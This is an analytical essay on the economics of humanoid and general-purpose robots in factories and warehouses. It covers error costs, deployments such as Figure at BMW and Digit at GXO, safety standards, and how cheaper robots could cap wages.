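| Stacking cartons on pallets | An unstable stack | Restacking, or damaged goods |
| Loading the drilling machine | A crooked part | A scrapped part, perhaps a broken drill |
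| Collecting parts into kits | A missing part | A delay for whoever needs the kit |
| Wiping and checking finished parts | A missed fault | A return or a complaint |
| Labelling cartons | The wrong label | Goods go to the wrong customer |

How soon somebody notices is often more important than how often the robot fails. The expected cost of errors for one piece of work is

*p* × (*d* × cost of an error caught on the spot + (1 − *d*) × cost of an error that gets through)

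where *p* is the share of pieces that go wrong and *d* is the share of those errors that somebody, or a sensor, catches immediately. Suppose the plant labels 21,000 cartons a year, the robot mislabels 1% of them, and sending goods to the wrong customer costs $50. If nobody catches any of the 210 errors, they cost $10,500 a year, as much as the labour the robot replaces. If a barcode scanner catches 90% of them and each takes $1 to correct, the cost falls to about $1,240. For a task with costly mistakes, a cheap check may be a better investment than a better robot.

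Mistakes in commercial laundry are easy to fix. Rivière and Denain report that Dyna's robots folded more than 200,000 towels for ten business customers in three months, and that 99% passed the quality check. The other 2,000 or so only had to be folded again.

Errors matter more in tasks with many steps. If a robot picks each part correctly 96% of the time and a kit has ten parts, only about 66% of the kits will be complete and correct. Small errors in position also matter more when a robot handles objects. Rivière and Denain note that a robot can be ten centimetres off course without harm when crossing a room, but not when reaching for a glass. They give this as the main reason robots that move things from place to place have spread faster than robots that handle objects.

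The most serious errors endanger people. A humanoid on legs has to balance constantly and falls if its motors stop, and Agility's Digit 5 weighs 129 kilograms. The company's chief technology officer told Understanding AI about a few robots that, after long use, began to fall when they crouched. A circuit board in the leg had been flexing until a cable came loose, and the cable slipped back in when the robot stood up, which hid the fault. The fault appeared only after thousands of steps, so a short trial would have missed it.

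Agility keeps its working robots in enclosures, away from people. This prevents injuries but makes it harder to put the robots directly into workers' places. MoveTheNeedle.news' *Agility joins Nasdaq as Digit humanoid robots expand* (2026) explains that Digit 5 is meant to work without barriers by detecting people and avoiding them, stopping or sitting down. Each stop delays the work. If people walking past held up the half-speed robot for a tenth of its hours, it would need about 6,220 hours a year to finish the eight tasks, slightly more than the 6,200 it has.

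### Figure's robots at BMW

Figure placed its second humanoid, Figure 02, at BMW's factory in Spartanburg, South Carolina, for eleven months. Its job was to take three sheet-metal parts from racks or bins and put them on a fixture, where ordinary robot arms welded them. Each part had to be within five millimetres of its target position, and the robot had about two seconds to place it.

To keep pace with the line, the robots had to complete each cycle within 84 seconds, including 37 seconds for loading, according to Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW*. Figure also wanted them to load all three parts correctly in more than 99% of cycles in each shift, with no interventions. These numbers were requirements and targets, and Assembly Magazine correctly calls them goals, though some accounts report them as results. Figure has not published the accuracy its robots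 achieved or how often people intervened.

According to the published totals, the robots ran for more than 1,250 hours and loaded more than 90,000 parts. That is about 72 parts an hour, or one set of three every 150 seconds. At the required 84 seconds per cycle, they would have loaded about 129 an hour, so they averaged about 56% of the required pace.

That doesn't necessarily mean the robots were too slow. The 90,000 parts amount to three for each of the 30,000 cars that Figure says they helped to build, so the speed of the production line may have limited their output. The running time may also include waiting and testing. The totals show that a humanoid can do one demanding task in a working factory for months, but not how much help it needed. Without that number, nobody outside the two companies can work out what an hour of its labour cost.

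Hardware failures were rare, according to Figure. The forearm, which packs many joints and electronics into a small space, failed most often, and the company redesigned the forearm's wiring for the next model.

BMW has continued with Figure's robots, which suggests it found the trial useful. In a later trial at Spartanburg, the robots move components from containers into trolleys. Ulrich Wieland, BMW's vice president for logistics, told The New York Times in August 2026 that the robots are "still slower than humans" but developing quickly, according to Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster*. This is better evidence about speed than anything Figure has released, because it comes from the customer.

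### Digit at GXO

Digit's work at GXO's warehouse in Flowery Branch, Georgia, is simpler and has gone on for longer. Wheeled robots bring plastic totes to Digit, which lifts them onto a conveyor, while Agility Robotics' software coordinates the handover. Commercial work began on 5 June 2024, according to the company's *Digit Deployed at GXO in Historic Humanoid RAAS Agreement*. About 17 months later, the company announced in *Digit Moves Over 100,000 Totes in Commercial Deployment* (2025) that Digit had moved more than 100,000 totes.

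This comes to just under 200 totes a day for the whole site. 钛媒体 compares this total with the output of a skilled warehouse worker, who typically moves dozens of totes an hour and hundreds in a shift, and concludes that the site's robots together do about one person's work.

The published numbers aren't enough to calculate the speed of one robot. Two hundred totes a day could mean one robot moving 25 an hour for eight hours, three robots each moving about three an hour for 20 hours, or a fast robot that spent most of the day waiting for totes. Agility's announcement doesn't give the number of robots, their hours, their speed or the interventions they needed.

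钛媒体 deals with the gap by assuming two robot speeds. At a fifth of human speed, moving a tote costs 2.3 times as much as it does with a person, and at a fifteenth, 6.9 times as much. These figures show how much the cost per tote depends on speed and don't measure Digit's actual cost. 钛媒体 also assumes that a rented robot works 20 hours a day, every day of the year, which is far more than its own estimate for Agility's robots.

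The same article gives an accuracy of about 98%, which doesn't appear in Agility's announcement. If that figure is right, errors occurred with about 2,000 of the 100,000 totes, or about four a day. If each error took five minutes to fix, an employee would spend 20 minutes a day on them. A large warehouse with staff nearby could easily manage this. In the invented plant, where the robot would handle many more pieces, the same error rate would turn a $4,000 gain into a loss.

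Better figures may come from Agility, which now has to report to shareholders every quarter. Black (2026), in *These Humanoid Robots Will Bring Clarity to All the Hype*, expects the reports to include commentary on how Agility's robots perform compared with human workers.

### Factories in China

China has far more humanoids than any other country, but its robot makers make modest claims about their factory work. Unitree has worked with car factories since 2024. Its founder, Wang Xingxing, said in 2026 that the robots there were limited to simple assembly, did less than human workers and needed retraining for each new task, according to Gasgoo's *With Bolt's Record Broken, Why Are Humanoid Robots Still Struggling* (2026). As a result, Unitree had not tried to sell them to factories on a large scale. Wang's account is credible because he had an incentive to overstate what the robots could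 do, but he didn't quantify how much less they did than human workers.

Even a fully booked Digit would be too expensive for an American plant if it worked at 30% of human speed, which is close to the fast end of the range in Epoch AI's survey. In China, much lower labor costs weaken the case for a robot, but humanoids also cost much less there.

Executives and researchers interviewed for Reuters' *China’s humanoid robots aren’t smart enough to take your job* (2026) said humanoid robots struggle when a task departs from the programmed routine. Tang Wenbin, who runs the robotics company Yuanli Lingji, told an industry panel that much of what people see is "dancing disguised as working."

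Some Chinese robots have nevertheless reached human speed at a single task. Robotera's parcel sorters did so after six months of adjustment on site. Rivière and Denain report that the battery maker CATL uses humanoids to plug connectors into battery packs and claims 99% reliability at the pace of a human worker. This job is difficult for a robot because the connectors hang on cables that twist and sag. Both tasks are large enough that a long period of improvement can be worthwhile.

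### Apollo 2 at Mercedes-Benz

The most recent factory result is from November 2026, when Google DeepMind released its robot model Gemini Robotics 2.5. Apollo 2, a humanoid made by Apptronik, used the model on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. The robot took metal brackets from bins of loose parts and put them into containers in the order the line needed them. One AI model kept track of the overall job and another moved the arms and hands.

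The robot succeeded 96% of the time. 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) notes that Google called the project a proof of concept and did not disclose how long it lasted, how many attempts it included or how fast the line ran. It is also unclear from the reports whether the 96% refers to single brackets or whole containers. With ten brackets per container, 96% per bracket would leave a third of the containers with at least one mistake.

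Collecting parts in a set order is very close to the kitting task in the invented plant, so this is encouraging evidence that a general-purpose robot can do such work. 科创板日报's *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型* (2026) reports that, according to Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, performance improved markedly after a few weeks of further training and dropped only a little when the robot moved to the real line. But 96% is too low for a plant with little money for help, unless the robot can correct most of its own mistakes.

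Success also varies widely between tasks. Google tested the new model against an earlier one on more than 200 tasks. Success at closing a toolbox lid rose from 0% to 93%, according to 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026). Moving a hanging cup to a table rose from 29% to 75%, and sweeping rubbish into a dustpan from 0% to 52%. The robots also worked 20–30% faster. These are large gains for one generation of the model, but the weakest results matter as much as the best for a plant that wants to pool tasks, because the robot pays for itself only if it can do nearly all of its tasks.

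### What robots can do without help

Rivière and Denain looked at 14 tasks in February 2026 and judged how close robots were to doing each one autonomously, taking the best available robot of any shape. They placed the tasks on a five-step scale:

| Stage | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Early research | Assembling IKEA furniture, cooking simple meals |
| Significant limits in the laboratory | Connecting cables inside a computer, inserting small objects precisely, watering plants, cleaning a kitchen, taking out the trash |
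| Validated in the laboratory | Sorting packages on a conveyor, folding laundry, tidying a bedroom |
| Pilot deployment | Carrying a person through a building, delivering food |
| Production deployment | Picking and placing varied goods, navigating underwater |

Of the eleven tasks that consist mainly of handling objects, only picking and placing had reached regular commercial use. Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that robots in such warehouse jobs succeed more than 99% of the time, and possibly 99.9%. At those rates, even the invented plant could afford the help. But these robots are specialised. Vulcan works in a zone without people and can barely move from its place. Boston Dynamics' Stretch unloads heavy boxes faster than a person, but an employee has to bring it to each container.

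Parts of the survey are already out of date. It put package sorting at the laboratory stage, partly because Figure's robot was about four times slower than an average worker in an hour-long demonstration. Robotera's results at the postal centre superseded that assessment within months.

Rivière and Denain consider generalisation a bigger obstacle than speed, and they warn against assuming it unless a demonstration shows it. Developers are now making bolder claims about it. In August 2026 the American company Generalist announced a model that could complete a new task after a single human demonstration, and Skild AI soon announced something similar for tasks of up to ten minutes, according to Understanding AI. But completing a task once is much easier than completing it 99 times in 100, and the plant's employees have to spend time dealing with the failures.

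Three of the plant's eight tasks resemble the picking and placing that robots already do well: emptying cartons, collecting parts into kits and stacking cartons. Fitting rubber feet is closer to precise insertion, where Rivière and Denain found robots three to five times slower than people and often unreliable. Even working at full speed without mistakes, a Digit that could do only the three easier tasks would replace $31,500 of labour a year and cost $80,000.

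## General-purpose robots against specialised machines and redesigned work

Even if Digit could do all eight of the invented plant's tasks at full speed and without mistakes, it would still have to compete with other ways of cutting the same labour bill, and its $4,000 a year would not be hard to beat.

The plant could order casings with the rubber feet moulded in, which removes the task. It could buy self-adhesive feet and a simple jig, so that a worker finishes in half the time. It could also pay another firm to fit the feet, buy a robot cell, or carry on as before.

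The table compares the yearly cost of one task under four of these choices, over five years and with no required return. It assumes that a redesign costs $10,000 and halves the work, and that a cell costs $104,000 plus $5,000 a year to run. The shared robot is a Digit that works 4,200 hours in all and costs $19.05 an hour, plus $500 a year to teach it each task.

| Hours a year | No change | Redesign | Shared Digit | Robot cell |
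|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | $1,500 | $2,750 | $1,450 | $25,800 |
| 350 | $10,500 | $7,250 | $7,170 | $25,800 |
| 1,000 | $30,000 | $17,000 | $19,550 | $25,800 |
| 2,000 | $60,000 | $32,000 | $38,600 | $25,800 |
| 4,000 | $120,000 | $62,000 | $76,700 | $25,800 |

A 50-hour task is hardly worth changing. At 350 hours, redesign and the shared robot cost about the same, and above roughly 1,590 hours the cell is cheapest. Special-purpose machines become the better choice when a plant makes several hundred thousand similar units a year, according to the calculation in the section on robot cells. If nobody can redesign the product, the shared Digit is cheapest from about 46 to 1,330 hours. This wide range depends on the robot having 4,200 hours of work. With only the plant's 2,800 hours, the robot costs $28.57 an hour, and using it for a 350-hour task costs as much as the task does now.

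The alternatives can also make the robot uneconomic without beating it at every task. If the plant redesigned its work to eliminate three of its eight tasks, the other five would take 1,750 hours. That labour is worth $52,500, too little to justify an $80,000 robot.

### Changing the product or sending the work out

Manufacturers often change the material to suit the machine. Policy Gradients describes attempts to automate sewing by stiffening the fabric with chemicals so that an ordinary robot can handle it like sheet metal. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Brooks says that soft shipping packages and the suction cups that lift them evolved together, and that suction is now the quickest way to pick up such a package. Even a greatly improved robot hand with fingers would be a worse tool for that job.

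Outsourcing instead combines small tasks from many plants into one large one. If fitting the feet takes 20 seconds per casing, 350 hours a year is enough for 63,000 casings, at about 17 cents each. A specialist would have to charge less than that, including freight. This would be difficult if the casings needed a separate trip, but much easier if the firm that moulds them fitted the feet before delivery. Tasks that must be done in the plant, such as emptying cartons or loading the drill, can't be outsourced.

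The learned models that guide humanoids can also guide specialised robots such as fixed arms. According to Policy Gradients, these models should lower the setup cost, which makes up most of the price of a cell. If they halved the $104,000, a cell would pay for itself at about 510 hours a year and would be cheaper than the shared Digit above about 780 hours. Progress in AI therefore lets general-purpose robots do more work, but also makes specialised robots the cheaper choice for some of it.

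Moulin (2025), in *Beyond the humanoid hype*, argues for specialised machines by pointing out that a dishwasher costs about $1,000 and washes dishes better than a humanoid costing $50,000 to $250,000. Moulin, who heads the warehouse robot maker Exotec, concedes that humanoids may suit varied work in spaces designed for people. The example also supports general-purpose robots, since somebody still has to clear the table, load the dishwasher and put the plates away. Specialised machines tend to leave small handling tasks like these, as the drilling machine does in the invented plant. A general-purpose robot could take over those tasks without competing with the machine.

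### Parcel sorting

Edwards, whose company sells parcel-handling robots, wrote in August 2026 that the best humanoid demonstrations of parcel sorting reached around 1,000 picks an hour in controlled conditions. Specialised robots manage between 1,300 and nearly 3,000, depending on the application.

In a ten-hour contest, Figure's F.03 humanoid robot sorted 12,732 packages, slightly fewer than an intern's 12,924, according to humanoid.guide's *Figure AI humanoid robot nearly matches intern in sorting test*. The robot averaged about 1,270 packages an hour. Figure's robots kept up almost the same pace in a 30-hour run, sorting more than 38,000 packages, according to TechRepublic's *Figure Humanoid Robots Sort Packages Non-Stop in 24/7 Demo*.

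Robotera's robots reached 1,200 parcels an hour at a Shenzhen postal centre in May, and the company now reports a peak of 1,500, according to TMTPost's *星动纪元自研具身分拣机器人落地十余个物流中心，分拣峰值达1500件/小时*. That figure comes from the company itself and doesn't show the robots' average speed. Still, humanoids have reached the speed of the slowest specialised machines, though the fastest specialised machines remain about twice as fast as the humanoids.

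How much that speed is worth depends on the site. China Post's Guangzhou centre, which also uses sorting robots, handles around 6.5 million items a day, according to Xinhua's *China's AI Robots Sort Up to 1,200 Parcels an Hour* (2026). If every item needed one pick and the machines ran 20 hours a day, the centre would need about 271 robots at 1,200 picks an hour but 108 at 3,000. Each faster machine could therefore cost two and a half times as much without raising the cost per parcel. If humanoids cost $80,000 a year each, as Digit does, the specialised machines would be cheaper per parcel at any price below $200,000 a year each.

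A depot that handles 5,000 parcels a day needs only one machine of either kind. The slower robot finishes in a little over four hours and the faster one in under two, but the time saved has no value unless the machine has other work to do. The humanoid might be able to spend the rest of the day loading vans or moving cages, but the published results so far are all for sorting.

Unloading trucks is another job where a specialised robot is far ahead of general-purpose ones. Boston Dynamics' Stretch, an arm on a wheeled base, has unloaded more than 50 million boxes, and the worldwide fleet handles about 800,000 a week, according to Robotics & Automation News' *Boston Dynamics says its Stretch robots have autonomously unloaded 50 million boxes* (2026). That is eight times the number of totes Digit moved at GXO in 17 months. This compares a whole fleet with one site, so it measures how widely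 each product is used rather than how fast each robot works.

### Why the first robots went to the largest sites

If general-purpose robots make most sense for small tasks, it seems odd that their makers keep placing them in huge warehouses. China Post's sorting centre in Hangzhou has 45 Robotera humanoids, and in *45 humanoidalnych robotów dostało pracę na poczcie* (2026) Łysoń asks why it needs robots with heads, torsos and hands when logistics companies have automated for decades without humanoids. GXO and the robot maker Apptronik plan to put up to 1,000 Apollo humanoids into warehouses over four years if trials succeed, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026).

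Edwards argues that high prices push humanoids towards the sites where they face the toughest competition. One leading developer put the cost of a humanoid at several hundred thousand dollars, and at that price the customer needs a multi-shift operation to keep it busy. But such a customer could spend the same money on specialised automation that handles more goods and pays off sooner.

Robot makers still have good reasons to sell to large warehouses. Present robots can reliably do only a few tasks, mostly picking up objects and putting them down, and a large warehouse has enough work of one kind to keep a robot busy all day. The maker teaches the task once and copies the result to every robot on the site. A large site also has technicians nearby when a robot stops. Selling to a large site also costs less per robot. If surveying a site, assessing its safety and training its staff cost an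 assumed $30,000, that comes to $300 a robot for an order of 100 and $30,000 for an order of one.

The customers' motives are less obvious, since they could buy the specialised machine instead. A logistics company that runs warehouses for other firms may not want fixed equipment that could outlast its contract with the client, whereas it can move a mobile robot to another building. Some customers probably also want early experience with the robots, as GXO's decision to expand before seeing a return suggests.

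These deployments therefore test the robots more than the economic argument. If a humanoid moved totes profitably, that would show the machine is reliable and cheap enough for one large task, but not that a plant could keep it busy with eight small ones. Humanoids might also be less economical than specialised machines in every big warehouse and still be worth using in places too small for those machines. A better test would be for a plant to move one robot between several unrelated tasks for a year and publish the hours it worked.

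### Does a drop-in replacement need a human shape?

Pointers Gone Wild's *Yes, We Do Want Humanoid Robots* argues for the human form because a robot shaped like a person can use buildings, furniture and tools designed for people. A robot on wheels can't climb stairs or get into a car unaided, and may struggle to reach a cable under a desk. Even if wheels made a robot 20% cheaper, the post argues, the saving wouldn't justify the lost abilities. The post also argues that robots learn by imitating people, which is easier when the bodies match, and that online video can provide training data. People upload about 82 years of video to YouTube every day, and much of it shows human movement.

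The post is mainly about household robots, and its argument for legs is stronger for homes than for factories. Most factory and warehouse floors are flat because pallet trucks and trolleys have to cross them. In the invented plant, legs would be useful only if some of the eight tasks involved climbing steps. If wheels cut the robot's price by 20%, the post's figure, it would cost $160,000 instead of $200,000. That would save $8,000 a year and triple the plant's yearly gain from $4,000 to $12,000. A wheeled base also uses no energy to stay upright.

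The argument from data mostly concerns arms and hands. A robot on feet or wheels can copy how a person folds a leaflet if it has similar reach and something like fingers. The human shape combines several separate design choices, so a plant operator may want human-like arms at bench height but no legs.

Legs help where a site has stairs, kerbs or narrow passages. Stacker notes that Digit can use the same stairs and hallways as human workers without a million-dollar retrofit of the building. If that figure is roughly right, a retrofit spread over five years costs $200,000 a year, as much as two and a half Digits. Rebuilding might therefore make sense for a site with work for twenty robots, but not for a site with work for only one.

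### Brooks's objections and the replies

Humanoid makers promise robots that can take over manual jobs from people and do them equally well for less money. Brooks calls such robots "plug compatible" with people and considers it fantasy to expect them within decades. He has a commercial interest because his current company makes wheeled warehouse robots, but readers can check most of his reasons themselves.

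Brooks's main objection is that a robot that learns from video gets no information about touch. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, including some 1,000 at the tip of each finger. Brooks describes an experiment in which a woman took seven seconds to pick a match from a box and light it. After researchers numbed her fingertips, she fumbled, dropped matches, and took four times as long.

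Brooks also disputes the analogy with other successes of machine learning. Speech recognition learned from huge amounts of data, but engineers first processed the sound with methods developed for telephone networks, where earlier work had established what a listener needs to hear. Image recognition and language models also relied on carefully prepared inputs. Nobody has a comparable way to record, store and play back touch. Brooks adds that nobody has built jointed fingers strong and durable enough for industrial use, so parallel-jaw grippers and suction cups still dominate.

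Readers of the essay raised several objections. One cited a woman born without a sense of touch who lives independently and has a job. Brooks replied that she is a law clerk, whereas a factory worker has to do things like find the right object in a bag without looking. Another reader suggested that other sensors could replace skin. Brooks didn't object, and said he was criticising the plan to learn dexterity from ordinary cameras alone. A third reader recalled that sceptics once thought machines could never master language from text, because words refer to things the machines had never experienced. This is a serious objection because language models did overcome that problem, but the same reader added that the internet supplied the text and that no equivalent store of hand movements exists.

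Evidence since Brooks wrote in 2025 favours his critics on some points. He cited a colleague's list of fifteen hard manual challenges for humanoids, including one with peanut butter. Robots have since learned to spread peanut butter and insert a key using cameras and more demonstrations (see the section on teaching). CATL says its humanoids plug in flexible cables as fast as a worker does. Figure, one of the two companies he criticised for relying on vision, has put touch sensors in the hands of its newest robot. This suggests he was right about the value of touch but too pessimistic about whether robot makers would add it.

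Brooks also predicted that the first profitable deployment of humanoids with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away. No customer has published accounts that would refute him, though progress in 2026 makes ten years look too long.

At the invented plant, the dispute matters most for pressing in rubber feet and folding leaflets, where a worker feels whether the foot has seated or the crease has caught. Stacking and labelling cartons need much less touch. If Brooks is right, the robot can't do some of the eight tasks, and the plant can't make money without them.

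His forecast for the shape of robots is easier to accept, because plant managers who want a cheap and useful machine would have no reason to object to a less human shape. He expects that over fifteen years humanoids will acquire wheels, one to three arms, simple grippers and extra eyes in odd places, and that people will still call them humanoids.

### Humanoids as transitional labour

Policy Gradients argues that humanoids will be useful mainly until factories are redesigned. When factories first replaced steam engines with electric motors, they kept the old layout, with many floors of machines crowded around a central source of power. Productivity barely improved. The large gains came later, after engineers gave each machine its own motor and arranged the building around the flow of work. On this view, a humanoid is like the first electric motors, a better component in an old design. A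 redesigned factory would have more varied machines and might need no human-shaped ones.

This argument could be right about large factories, and humanoids could still be useful elsewhere for a long time. Redesign has a fixed cost, as other automation does, and a company building a new car plant can afford it more easily than a firm with 15 employees in a rented building. Humanoids can also be worth buying during a transition to redesigned work, which only has to last as long as the robot does. A plant that recovers the price of a humanoid in five years doesn't lose money on it if a better layout becomes available in the tenth.

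Robot makers bear more of the risk. They need years of large sales to bring costs down, and their biggest customers are the most able to redesign the work instead.

### Fences as an integration cost

A two-legged robot collapses when its power is cut, so it can't be made safe that way, as an ordinary machine can. Agility has so far kept its Digit robot behind barriers because of the danger of a fall.

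Brooks advises people to stay at least three metres from a full-size walking robot. A falling full-size robot releases far more energy than the small humanoids that seem harmless in videos. Doubling every dimension of a robot multiplies its mass by eight and doubles the distance its centre of mass falls, so a fall releases about sixteen times as much energy. If the centre of mass of a 129-kilogram Digit 5 dropped by 80 centimetres, it would release about 1,000 joules, as much as a 10-kilogram sack falling from a third-floor window. Brooks adds that a robot drives its legs with powerful motors to keep its balance, and a flailing metal leg can injure someone even if the body misses them.

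Fencing in each robot solves this but takes up floor space. Daniel Diez, Agility's chief business officer, said a warehouse can't surround each of 150 robots with "a 10-by-20 plexiglass set of walls", according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026). If he meant feet, the enclosures would cover 30,000 square feet (about 2,800 square metres).

Fencing would be a worse problem for the invented plant. Guarding makes up 8–12% of the price of a typical cell, or $8,300 to $12,500 for a $104,000 cell. Fencing all eight stations would cost $67,000 to $100,000, or $13,000 to $20,000 a year over five years, which is several times what the robot saves. People couldn't use a station while the robot was inside, and the fences wouldn't protect anyone when the robot crossed the open floor between stations. A robot confined to an enclosure can do one large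 task but can't be shared among small ones, so the whole argument depends on the robot being allowed to work near people.

Wheels remove much of the danger because a robot with a wide, heavy base can stop and stay standing without power, though its arms can still hit somebody. Claims Journal describes legged humanoids as less predictable than wheeled ones and a bigger safety risk near people.

### The missing standard

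Companies that build or install machinery rely on published standards to show it is safe, but no existing standard fully covers robots that balance actively. The standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes them, the one for industrial robot arms doesn't cover the risks of moving about, and the one for service robots doesn't apply to industrial sites, according to the proposal for a new standard submitted to ISO, the International Organization for Standardization. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* reports that Agility, which makes the Digit robot, proposed the new standard itself.

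The resulting standard, ISO 25785-1, was a committee draft under consultation by mid-2026. A wider enquiry and approval normally come before publication. ISO says the standard will cover robots that move on legs, wheels or by other means, need active control to stay balanced, and could become unstable without power. It applies only in workplaces that exclude or restrict the public. It excludes robots whose speed and direction an operator controls entirely, so it would not cover a humanoid that someone steers remotely all day.

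This first part covers the robot. ISO plans to develop a separate second part on installing such robots for particular uses. An employer needs both, because a robot that is safe on an empty floor may not be safe carrying a tray of drill bits past a doorway. ANSI explains that American standards for other industrial mobile robots already have separate parts for the robot, the system and the user's responsibilities.

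China is pursuing its own standards for humanoid robots. Its industry ministry proposed in August 2026 to develop at least 100 key standards by 2028, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026). On 2 December the ministry announced a consultation on plans for mandatory national standards, including mechanical and electrical safety, Xinhua reports. Both are still plans, so finished rules are some way off.

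A plant can use a robot without a fence even if no standard covers it, but doing so costs more. The plant has no agreed test to ask the supplier for, and may have to pay for its own assessment and persuade its insurer. A large warehouse operator can afford this. For the invented plant, a single $20,000 assessment would use up five years of the robot's savings.

### What Digit 5 claims

Agility Robotics says Digit 5 will have *cooperative* safety. Its *Built for the Real World* defines this as working in the same space as people, at a safe distance and without barriers. This is a lower level than *collaborative* safety, in which a person and a robot can handle the same object at the same time. Before Digit 5 appeared, Melonee Wise, then at Agility, told Tech Briefs that no humanoid had reached even the cooperative level.

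Digit 5 can sit down when somebody comes near, so that it won't fall far if its power is cut. It also warns people with lights and sounds before it moves. A separate safety controller backs up the main system, according to Koetsier (2026), in *Agility Launches Digit 5*, so a mistake by the AI can still be overridden.

Customers can't yet confirm any of this. In March 2026 Agility still said it was on track to deliver the first cooperatively safe humanoid that year, but delivery has since been delayed to 2027. Le Fil Robotique's *Le Digit 5 d'Agility gagne de nouvelles jambes* (2026) reports that the company also plans to sell the robot in the European Union and Britain, and is seeking the CE marking it needs there. A commenter on Brooks's essay who appears to work for Agility had called 24 months a conservative estimate for a robot that could leave its enclosure. That estimate, counted from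 2025, roughly matches the new delivery date.

A polished demonstration shows little about the rare and confusing situations that determine whether a robot is safe, as Koetsier (2026) points out in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*. If a dangerous fall happened once in 10,000 hours on average, a robot in the invented plant would probably work for more than two years without one. Agility's 65,000 hours of operation are useful experience, but its earlier robots worked those hours behind barriers, where a fall could damage only the robot and the goods.

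Even if Digit 5 works as described, a "safe distance" could be hard to keep in a small building. The three metres of clearance all round that Brooks advises takes up about 28 square metres, compared with about 19 inside one of Diez's enclosures. Agility may be able to justify a much shorter distance. If not, the plant could run the robot at night, when the building is empty. At full speed the eight tasks take 11.2 hours, which fits between two day shifts with time left for charging. Workers would be out of the robot's reach, but they would not be there to pick up anything it dropped.

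## What cheaper flexible robots would do to jobs and wages

The hypothetical plant gains from a robot if an hour of the robot's work costs less than the $30 it costs to have a person do an hour of work. The same comparison limits what the people who now do the work can earn. The limit is easiest to derive for a robot that can do everything a worker does and that employers can buy in any number, though no such robot exists yet.

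### The wage ceiling

Suppose a plant needs *H* hours of manual work a year. It can hire people for *L* hours at a fully loaded labour cost of *w* an hour, and buy *R* human-equivalent hours of robot work at *c* each. It pays

*w* × *L* + *c* × *R*, where *L* + *R* = *H*

Moving one hour of work from a person to a robot changes the total by *c* − *w*. If *w* is higher than *c*, every hour moved saves money, so the plant goes on until it employs nobody. People keep the work only if

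*w* ≤ *c*

This wage ceiling applies to the employer's total cost for an hour of labour, so the worker's own wage is lower. It has no effect where people already cost less than the robot.

In March 2026, American private employers paid an average of $36.26 per hour worked in production, transport and material-moving jobs, of which $24.74 was wages, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employer Costs for Employee Compensation* (2026). They paid an average of $23.63 an hour in service jobs, such as cleaning and cooking.

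Labour is far cheaper elsewhere. Production workers at China's larger enterprises earned an average of 80,739 yuan in 2025, according to the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Average Annual Wages of Employees in Urban Units in 2025*. That is about $4.75 an hour, excluding the employer's social insurance contributions, at 6.8 yuan to the dollar and 48 hours a week, China's average according to Trading Economics. Bangladesh raised the minimum wage for garment workers from $100 to $136 a month in November 2026, according to The Pioneer's *Bangladesh raises garment workers' minimum wage by 36% after protests* (2026). The new minimum is about 65 cents an hour for a 48-hour week.

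The table shows how far labour costs would have to fall for people to match a robot at three different costs per human-equivalent hour:

| Workers | Cost per hour now | Robot at $30 | Robot at $15 | Robot at $5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US production, transport and material moving | $36.26 | −17% | −59% | −86% |
| US service occupations | $23.63 | no change | −37% | −79% |
| Chinese production workers | about $4.75, plus contributions | no change | no change | little or no change |
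| Bangladeshi garment workers on the minimum wage | about $0.65 | no change | no change | no change |

If wages stayed the same share of labour costs, the average American in the first row would earn about $20.50 an hour under a $30 ceiling, $10.20 under a $15 ceiling and $3.40 under a $5 ceiling. A legal minimum wage would stop pay from falling that far, but employers would then buy robots instead of hiring. A $5 ceiling is a long way off, since even the imagined $20,000 robot would cost $7.10 an hour when fully booked.

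Robots would therefore put pressure on wages in rich countries first, but workers in poor countries could still lose their jobs to robots abroad. If a shirt takes half an hour to sew, the labour costs about 33 cents at the Bangladeshi minimum wage, while a robot in the United States that costs $5 an hour would do it for $2.50. A 20% tariff on a shirt imported at $10 adds $2, so freight of about 20 cents would make the American shirt cheaper. This assumes a robot that can handle cloth as well as a person, which nobody has built.

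The ceiling on wages also depends on how busy an employer can keep the robot. A purchased Digit working at human speed costs $12.90 an hour if it works 6,200 hours a year, but $28.57 if it works only 2,800, as in the invented plant. A warehouse worker would therefore face a much lower ceiling than someone doing the same work in a small plant. The difference would probably shrink over time, because people who lost warehouse jobs would apply to small plants and accept lower pay.

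Cheaper goods would make up for some of the lost pay. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) puts labour's share of income in British production and construction at around 50%. If labour were half the cost of everything workers buy, and all that labour became 59% cheaper, prices would fall by about 29%. A worker whose pay fell by 59% could then buy about 41% less. Robots might reduce prices further by making materials and machinery cheaper, though they would have little effect on the price of land.

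### Which assumptions fail first

Employers can't buy flexible robots in large numbers today. At most a few thousand humanoids began paid manual work in the first half of 2026. While robots are this scarce, wages limit robot prices more than the reverse. If American labour cost $36.26 an hour and a maker could supply robot work for $15, the maker could charge almost $36 and keep the difference. Wages would come under serious pressure only when competing makers had enough robots to undercut each other.

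Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, derives a version of the ceiling that allows for scarcity. The model describes an economy with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all economically valuable work if it has enough computing power. For physical work, Restrepo assumes that the AI can control whatever machines it needs, and counts energy along with computing power as the scarce resource. In the long run, people with a given skill earn at most

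*A* × CEU

where CEU, or compute-equivalent units, is the amount of those resources needed to do their most demanding work, and *A* is what one unit could produce elsewhere. Applied to robots, the same reasoning makes the ceiling depend on the robot's best alternative use. If an hour of robot time could produce $40 of something else, no employer would use it to save $30 of carton stacking. In Restrepo's model, average wages end up higher than before AGI, even though labour's share of total income falls towards zero.

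Restrepo also distinguishes *bottleneck* work, which has to grow for the economy to keep growing, from *supplementary* work, which doesn't. Machines eventually do all the bottleneck work but may leave some supplementary work to people. Fortune (2026) takes this to mean that most of what people do isn't important enough to bother replacing. That may protect jobs but not pay, because in the model people keep this work only by doing it for less than the machines would cost.

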